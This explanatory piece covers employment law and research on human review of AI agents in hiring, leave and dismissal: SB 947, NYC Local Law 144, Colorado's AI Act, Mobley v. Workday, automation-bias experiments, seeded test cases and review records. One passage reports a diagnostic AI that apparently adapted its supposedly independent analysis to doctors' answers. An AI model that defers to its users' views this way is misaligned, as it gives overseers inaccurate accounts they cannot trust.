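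If no reviewer meets the test, the employer must tell people in advance that it uses the technology and explain on request how it used the technology to reach a decision about them. It must usually also let them opt out, but one exception applies if they can appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. An employer avoids all these duties if its reviewer meets the test from the start, so the rules give employers a more direct incentive to provide meaningful review than SB 947 does.

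SB 947 adds to the privacy rules, and a large company that dismisses someone may have to follow both. If the company uses a proper reviewer, the privacy rules may not apply. But if it relied primarily on the agent, it still owes the picker notice under SB 947, however carefully the reviewer corroborated the decision.

### What a reviewer changes in New York and Colorado

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers tools that screen job applicants or candidates for promotion, but it doesn't require a person to review anyone's application. Instead, an employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

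The law covers a tool only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules limit this to three situations:

- the employer relies only on the tool's score, classification or recommendation
- it gives that output more weight than any other criterion
- it uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgment

This gives employers a reason to add a reviewer but little reason to make the review meaningful. If a recruiter gives an agent's score, the applicant's experience and an interview equal weight, the employer doesn't need an audit, even if the score changes the outcome for many applicants. The recruiter could officially give experience slightly more weight but then follow the score in nearly every case. The employer would be breaking the law if the score really carried more weight, but an outsider would find that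 hard to prove.

The case for the exemption is weaker when the agent first reduces 1,000 applications to 60. A recruiter may weigh several factors for those 60, but the agent rejected the other 940 on its ranking alone. The employer would probably need an audit for that first stage, however good the final interviews are.

Colorado chose a broader threshold when it passed its AI Act in 2024. The Act covers AI that is a "substantial factor" in an important decision, including one about employment. AI meets this test if its output assists the decision and could alter the outcome, even if it isn't the main reason for the decision. Adding a recruiter therefore wouldn't take the agent outside the Act, unless the recruiter ignored its output completely.

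The 2024 Act also let people appeal an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. Adding a nominal reviewer before the decision would not have changed an employer's duties, so employers had less reason to do it, but they needed a real reviewer for appeals. On appeal, as in Britain, the storekeeper could have explained her experience herself.

In 2025, Colorado lawmakers postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026 to allow more time for changes, so the 2024 wording shows how a broad threshold works but is not a guide to employers' current duties there. National Law Review still lists Colorado among the places that restrict automated employment decisions, along with Connecticut, Illinois, New York City and Texas.

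| Rule | When the duties begin | What a careful reviewer changes |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 947 | The employer relies primarily on the system to discipline or dismiss | Meets the duty to corroborate, but the employer still owes a notice |
| California, privacy rules | Nobody who meets the three requirements takes part in the decision | The duties no longer apply |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The tool's output is the only or weightiest factor, or overrules other conclusions | The audit is no longer needed, if other factors really count for as much |
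| Colorado, 2024 text | The output assists the decision and could alter it | Very little before the decision, but the employer needs a reviewer for appeals |

### Mobley v. Workday

American discrimination law can also apply to automated rejections, whether or not a person reviewed them. The most important test so far is Derek Mobley's 2023 lawsuit against the software company Workday, rather than the employers that had turned him down. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), he claimed that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled.

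Workday's defence relies on human oversight. In *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, the company told The Spokesman-Review that its tools "don't make hiring decisions", that customers keep full control of hiring, and that the software looks only at job qualifications. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason, even if nobody meant it to.

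In July 2024, Lin also allowed the applicants to argue that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. She reasoned that the employers had allegedly handed over part of a traditional hiring function, because the software recommended some candidates and rejected others. The ruling decided only that the claim could proceed, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminated or that Workday is liable.

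The case has grown since then. In May 2025, Lin provisionally let the age claims go ahead as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. In June 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The applicants then asked for class status on claims about age, sex, disability and race, as Hoff reported in September (2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). On 10 November, Workday urged the court not to let them proceed as a group, arguing that they couldn't show its tools had been used against them all in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*).

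The role of reviewers could matter a great deal to that dispute. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, the applicants say Workday used the same screening technology for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether it discriminates. If some employers read every application and others rejected everyone with a low score, the same software might have affected applicants very differently. Evidence of careful review could therefore help Workday divide the group, while evidence that recruiters nearly always followed the software would help the applicants.

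Even if the applicants win, employers can still be liable. An employer is responsible for its own hiring practices, though an agent's vendor may share that responsibility. Having a human reviewer isn't a complete defence either, because a disparate impact claim concerns the pattern of results, and a recruiter who approves every rejection doesn't change that pattern. President Trump told federal agencies in 2025 to stop relying on disparate impact where possible, but the applicants in this case are private citizens and can still use it.

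### Leave that counts as an absence

Federal law may protect the warehouse picker more than SB 947 does. The Family and Medical Leave Act gives eligible employees up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave a year for reasons such as their own serious illness or the care of a seriously ill parent. Employees are generally eligible if their employer has at least 50 employees and they have worked there for a year and for at least 1,250 hours in the past 12 months. The employer cannot count this leave as an absence under its attendance policy.

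The Act has no special rule for automated decisions and doesn't require a human to review them. But if the picker's four days qualified and the company dismissed her because of them, the company would be responsible for the violation whether a manager or an agent had miscounted. She could also sue for lost pay and her job back, which she can't do directly under SB 947.

In April 2024 the Department of Labor applied these principles to AI in a bulletin to its field staff. The department warned that, without responsible human oversight, an automated system could wrongly deny leave, miscalculate an employee's remaining leave or demand more medical information than the law allows. It wrote the bulletin in response to President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, so the bulletin may no longer represent the department's policy.

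The bulletin was only guidance, so the Act's requirements would be the same without it. An employer still has to make sure protected leave is recorded in the attendance system before an agent counts absences. From July 2027, a California employer that fails to do so could also break state law, because SB 947 forbids using an automated system to violate federal employment law.

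## Which arrangements make review work, and how can it be tested?

Most laws on automated decisions set out what a review must achieve and leave the employer to arrange it. Researchers have tested many of the arrangements in medicine, shopping or office work rather than HR, and several popular ideas had little effect. The most useful steps are probably to have reviewers judge some cases before they see the agent's recommendation, to give them evidence they can check quickly, and to inspect a random sample of the people the agent rejected. Automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so employers also need to test their own reviewers.

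### Judging the file before seeing the recommendation

A recruiter who reads the agent's note, "reject: no logistics experience", before the application may look for reasons to agree with it. If they read the application and record their own decision before seeing the note, it can't influence that decision. Any disagreement then gives them a specific reason to look again.

Some evidence suggests that presentation order matters. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people Amazon products such as a camera and a dog leash. Participants then saw an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in random order. The summary influenced them more when they saw it first, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. Participants often underestimated how much the summary had affected them. The finding may not apply to hiring, but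 placing the CV above the agent's summary of it would take very little effort.

Making people commit to a decision before they see the AI's recommendation has had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which this and similar interruptions reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But it also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such methods did not reduce bias in judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

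Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to use an AI either from the start of a case or after recording their own answers. Doctors who used it from the start scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who started with the AI scored about nine percentage points higher. However, the AI scored close to 90% by itself, so it seldom needed correcting. Answering first should help most when the AI is often wrong, which this trial couldn't test.

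The doctors may also have influenced the AI. Everett and colleagues instructed it to analyse the case independently, but saw signs that it adapted its analysis to the doctor's answers. An employer should therefore hide the reviewer's decision from the agent until the agent has made its recommendation.

Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the agent's recommendation must read the whole file, and a recruiter can't do that for 300 applications in two hours. An employer could require this only for dismissals and a random sample of applications. Even a sample would help the employer measure how much the agent influences reviewers. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment that, for the same reason, showed workers the AI's recommendation only after they had made a choice.

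*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes what the employer could learn from cases in which the recruiter and the agent initially disagreed. If the recruiter was right and the agent wrong, the employer can see whether the recruiter kept their decision or gave way. If the recruiter was wrong and the agent right, the employer can see whether the recruiter accepted the correction or resisted it. If the two agreed from the start, the employer can't tell whether the recruiter relied on the agent.

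### Asking for reasons and showing explanations

Many approval screens ask for a reason only when the reviewer disagrees. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar imbalance with 2,784 people who checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type the correct one. Those who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones.

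Their overall accuracy didn't fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. It was slightly higher in the simple comparison (68% versus 66%) and unchanged once the researchers accounted for differences between participants. Extra work therefore discourages overrides but doesn't always make decisions worse.

An employer can remove the imbalance by asking reviewers for a short reason whether they agree or disagree with the agent. A blog post, *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater*, similarly advises making disagreement as easy as agreement. Direct tests of this arrangement are hard to find, and Beck and colleagues did not require reasons for agreement. At 20 seconds each, reasons for 300 decisions would also take up 100 minutes of the recruiter's two hours. Reviewers might copy the agent's note into the box, so the form should ask for a fact from the file that the note doesn't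 mention.

The wording of the question may matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks and the drafts that followed them. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, participants either answered questions about the plan's assumptions, considered what would happen if a step changed, did both, or did neither.

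People who examined the assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than those who considered changes, although participants rated the questions about changes more helpful. According to the abstract, examining assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but the improvement over having no questions was not statistically significant. The method is still worth trying in input review. Someone who asked what the warehouse agent assumed about logistics might have noticed that its definition excluded hospital stores.

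Explanations are a popular way to try to improve review, but they have a poor record. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that written reasoning made people more likely to follow wrong suggestions about tutoring, while highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and whether offenders would commit another crime. Analysis written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or how often they followed wrong recommendations. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that users found detailed reasoning helpful but relied on the AI about as much as before.

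Five studies with a total of 731 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog*, suggest that explanations reduce overreliance only when checking the AI's answer takes less effort than doing the task without it. For the hospital storekeeper, the agent could quote "manager, hospital supply store, six years" beside the criterion "experience at a haulage or warehousing firm". A recruiter could then spot the mistake in seconds. A fluent paragraph about her lack of relevant experience would take longer to read and be harder to check. Quotations can't show what the agent left out, so the full application should be one click away.

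### Limiting the caseload

An employer can set a caseload by dividing the time available by the time a proper check takes. At four and a half minutes per file, a reviewer can check 26 files in two hours rather than 300. Reviewing the same number of files this way requires more staff time.

Reviewers need time to check an AI's output properly, but having time doesn't guarantee that they will. Beck and colleagues cite research that found people anchored more strongly on an AI's output when they had little time. Their own results are less clear. Participants spent about 55 seconds on each figure whether they judged it correctly or not. But once the researchers accounted for other differences, people who spent longer on the whole task were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct figures.

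A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants didn't meaningfully offset the difficulty of the task either, perhaps because it was small and most people had little chance of winning it. Attitudes mattered more, since participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate. An employer could avoid choosing only AI enthusiasts as reviewers. But *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that automation bias has organisational as well as personal causes, and the employer also controls the workload.

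### A second reviewer, a delay or an appeal

Suppose two recruiters work independently, each catching 40% of the agent's errors and wrongly overturning 10% of its correct recommendations. The effect of adding the second recruiter depends on who can override the agent.

| Rule | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overturned |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40% | 10% |
| Either of two can override | 64% | 19% |
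| Both must agree to override | 16% | 1% |

Letting either reviewer stop a dismissal makes sense, because wrongly dismissing someone is usually worse than wrongly keeping them for another week. For less serious decisions, doubling the cost of review may not be worthwhile. The figures also apply only if the reviewers judge each case independently. If both read the same one-line note, they will probably miss the same errors.

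A second reviewer can also make the first less careful. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) applied their oversight framework to a hiring example and identified a risk that it would become unclear which of two overseers was responsible. This was a planning exercise, not an experiment. An employer could reduce the risk by giving each reviewer a different task. In a dismissal, for example, one could check the records while the other hears the employee's account.

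A delay gives someone outside the review a chance to notice a mistake, but only if they know what is about to happen. Ibrahim Diallo found out that the system had terminated him when his key card stopped working. An agent could instead tell the employee and their current manager that the contract appears to have ended, then wait two working days before taking any harmful step. Waiting does little harm when the next step is deleting a mailbox or sending a rejection, but it would be a poor choice for an urgent leave request.

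An appeal would let the storekeeper explain her experience herself. It should go to a new reviewer, because the recruiter who approved her rejection might want to defend that decision. The new reviewer should read her explanation and application before seeing the agent's note, and must be able to reopen her application while the job is still vacant.

Reviewing only appeals takes less time than reading every rejected file. If 5% of 940 rejected applicants appealed and each appeal took 15 minutes, a reviewer would need about 12 hours, compared with 70 hours to read all 940 files. But the people who appeal may differ from the others whom the agent wrongly rejected.

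### Every case, or a sample and the exceptions?

Reviewing every case gives each person a chance of individual attention before a decision takes effect. It can catch an unusual mistake that affects only one person, and it lets the reviewer use facts that the agent lacks. These are strong advantages if the reviewer has time to check each case properly.

With a human on the loop, the agent handles ordinary cases while a person examines exceptions and a random sample. This saves time and lets the person study a few cases properly. However, checking a sample may not directly correct more wrong decisions than a quick look at every case. Suppose 30 of 300 rejections are wrong. A hurried recruiter who skims all 300 and catches one error in ten corrects three. A careful recruiter who checks 26 random files will find two or three errors on average, but is more likely to learn why they happened. The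 employer can then correct the criteria and run all 300 applications again.

Some errors show up only when many cases are compared. Gaube and colleagues describe an AI that scores recorded job interviews and may mark down people whose first language isn't English, because it transcribes their answers badly. A hiring manager can check the sound quality of one interview and ignore that interview's score. In their design, a technician also compares scores between groups and can stop the system. A compliance officer judges whether the reported problems are unfair to a group.

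Reviewing exceptions is not enough, because somebody has to recognise them first. The agent expressed no doubt about the storekeeper, so it wouldn't have flagged her application. People may also report fewer doubts when they have an AI's answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants with access to AI advice withheld judgment less often, and their share of correct answers was about 18 percentage points lower. Higher stakes did not significantly change either effect. A random sample should therefore include cases that both the agent and the reviewer considered easy.

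Human-on-the-loop oversight suits routine leave requests, provided that a manager still decides refusals and unusual cases and HR checks a sample of approvals and the resulting pay records. In Campbell's *AI and human judgement* (2026), Mollie Eckersley of the HR firm BrightHR similarly recommends AI mainly for low-risk, reversible administrative tasks. Her recommendation is professional advice and does not test either arrangement.

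For screening, the choice depends on the number of applicants. A recruiter can read 40 applications in three hours, so there is little reason to skip any. With 1,000 applicants, the employer should review the criteria beforehand, read the shortlist and check a random sample of rejections before telling anyone the result. Onrec's *AI agents are entering recruitment. Where should human judgement begin?* (2026) also recommends comparing the shortlist with a sample of unselected applications. In Europe and Britain, applicants whose rejections nobody reviewed would still be entitled to the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

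Every dismissal needs to be reviewed. Most employers dismiss few people compared with the number of applications they receive, and a mistake can take away someone's livelihood, so it is reasonable to spend half a day checking the records, hearing the employee and getting a second opinion. Reviewing a sample might reveal that the agent misreads attendance records, but only after people had lost their jobs.

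### Why an override rate proves little

Suppose a reviewer overrides 20 of every 1,000 recommendations. That 2% could describe three very different situations.

| Agent's errors in 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations overturned | Override rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 80 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 2% | 40 |

The reviewer in the top row catches every error, the one in the middle row catches a fifth of them, and the one in the bottom row doubles the number of wrong decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes the related point that agreement with an AI doesn't show whether its advice changed someone's mind or whether they were right to follow it.

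The override rate combines three unknown quantities:

override rate = c × e + w × (1 − e)

Here e is the agent's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and w is the share of correct recommendations the reviewer overturns. An employer that knows only the override rate can't work out e, c or w. A target for overrides would make matters worse, because reviewers could meet it by overturning correct recommendations.

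### Testing reviewers with known errors

Seeded test cases can estimate c. The employer puts cases with known errors into the queue and counts how many the reviewer finds. It could, for example, include an invented applicant who ran a hospital store and whose recommendation reads "no logistics experience". Adding invented cases with correct recommendations would also give an estimate of w. The employer could then rearrange the formula to estimate the agent's error rate:

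e = (override rate − w) ÷ (c − w)

If the reviewer overrides 2% of real cases, finds a fifth of the seeded errors and never overturns a correct recommendation, the agent's error rate is about 10%. This method works only if the seeded cases are about as hard as real ones and the reviewer overrides wrong recommendations more often than correct ones.

How many errors reviewers catch depends heavily on how difficult the errors are. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of a table, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules. An employer that tests its reviewers by planting only misspelt names or wrong dates could conclude that they are excellent, even if they would miss most errors that require understanding the rules.

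Planting known errors can also expose weaknesses in expert reviewers. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with deliberately wrong AI advice. Very experienced radiologists gave correct ratings 82% of the time when the advice was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rate fell from 80% to 20%.

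Almost a third of those mammograms came with wrong advice, which is probably far more than in most real queues. Reviewers may look less carefully when they rarely meet an error, and harder when they expect a test. A small test also gives an uncertain result. If a recruiter finds four of 20 seeded errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 44%. The employer should repeat the test over several months and make sure that no seeded case can trigger a real email, payment or dismissal.

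### Review times, second readings and overturned decisions

Review times are useful for spotting impossible workloads. Someone who approves 50 applications in one minute can't have read them in that minute, and the log might also show that they never opened the CVs. But a long review could include a phone call, and a quick one might follow an earlier reading of the file. Review times and records of opened files can therefore identify cases that need investigation, but they can't establish whether the reviewer judged those cases well.

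For a second reading, the employer asks another qualified person to judge a random sample of completed cases, including approvals and overrides. That person shouldn't know what the agent recommended or what the original reviewer decided. The experiments in *Better Together* used a similar precaution in their final interviews.

If the second reader usually supports the original reviewer's overrides, those overrides were probably sensible. If the second reader often rejects recommendations that the original reviewer approved, the original reviewer may be missing errors. Two people can share a wrong idea of logistics, so their agreement doesn't prove that a decision was right. Zhao and Wei recommend recording how serious the errors are as well as how many of them reviewers correct. Rejecting a strong applicant with an unusual career should count for more than misspelling a job title.

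Tracking overturned decisions shows what the review missed. If a manager reverses a refused request on appeal because the agent used the wrong leave balance, the employer has found an error and can look for others like it. A low number of appeals is ambiguous, because people may have accepted good decisions or not known how to challenge bad ones. The share of appeals that succeed is also hard to interpret, because the people with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal.

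When a reviewer reinstates applicants, the employer can also track how they do at interview and in the job. It can't do this for applicants it never interviewed, so it has to check some of their files.

### How many rejected files to check

If a share p of rejections is wrong and someone checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a share p of rejections is wrong, the chance that a sample of n rejected files contains no errors is (1 − p)^n. In the example of 1,000 applicants, 55 of the 940 rejections were wrong, so p is 5.9%. Checking 50 files then gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error and takes less than four hours. If only 1% of rejections are wrong, a 95% chance requires checking 299 files, which takes more than 22 hours.

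This assumes that the checker recognises every error they see. If they recognise only a share r, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − rp)^n. The table gives the number of files needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one error. It includes a checker who recognises 31% of errors, the share of the hardest errors that participants recognised in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

| Share of rejections that are wrong | Files needed if the checker recognises every error | Files needed if they recognise 31% |
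|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 96 |
| 5.9% | 50 | 164 |
| 2% | 149 | 482 |
| 1% | 299 | 965 |

The formula assumes a very large number of files. With only 940 rejections, the checker would need to review somewhat fewer files, especially for the larger samples. The checker must also choose the files at random. An employer could separately check applicants with career breaks or unusual job titles, which may find errors faster, but it couldn't use those results to estimate the error rate for everyone.

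A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how common errors are. Three errors in 50 files suggest a rate of 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Finding no errors doesn't prove that the agent is safe, because even with an error rate of almost 6%, about one in 20 samples of that size would contain none. An employer that hires regularly can get a more precise estimate by combining samples from several vacancies, provided the agent and its instructions haven't changed much.

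### What the records should contain

A log that contains only a name, a time and "approved" can't distinguish a meaningful review from a nominal sign-off. *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater* proposes a fuller record for each decision, including the software version, the evidence shown and the reviewer's authority. It is an opinion piece, but its list covers many of the facts an outsider would need. For each case, the employer should keep

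- the version of the agent, its instructions and the criteria it applied
- the application, leave record or other evidence it used, and any information it lacked
- the recommendation and explanation as they appeared on the reviewer's screen
- the reviewer's name, role, training and power to change the result
- which documents they opened, how long they spent and how many other cases they had that day
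- their decision before seeing the recommendation, if the employer asked for one, and their final decision with its reason
- what the agent did next, and any appeal, correction or reversal

The employer also needs records of the whole process. These should include the results of seeded tests, second readings and samples of rejected cases, and the number of cases behind each result. They should also include what the employer changed after finding a problem. If several samples show that the agent rejects people from hospital stores and nobody corrects the criteria, the checks have had no practical effect.

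Suppose two recruiters each override 1% of recommendations. One opens most files and finds 18 of 20 difficult errors planted as a test. The other handles 300 cases in two hours, rarely opens an application and finds two of the 20. An outsider could tell them apart by their file access, speed and test results. The outsider should choose some of the cases to check, because an employer could present only its best examples. A qualified person should then reread those cases, because a complete record can still document a bad decision.
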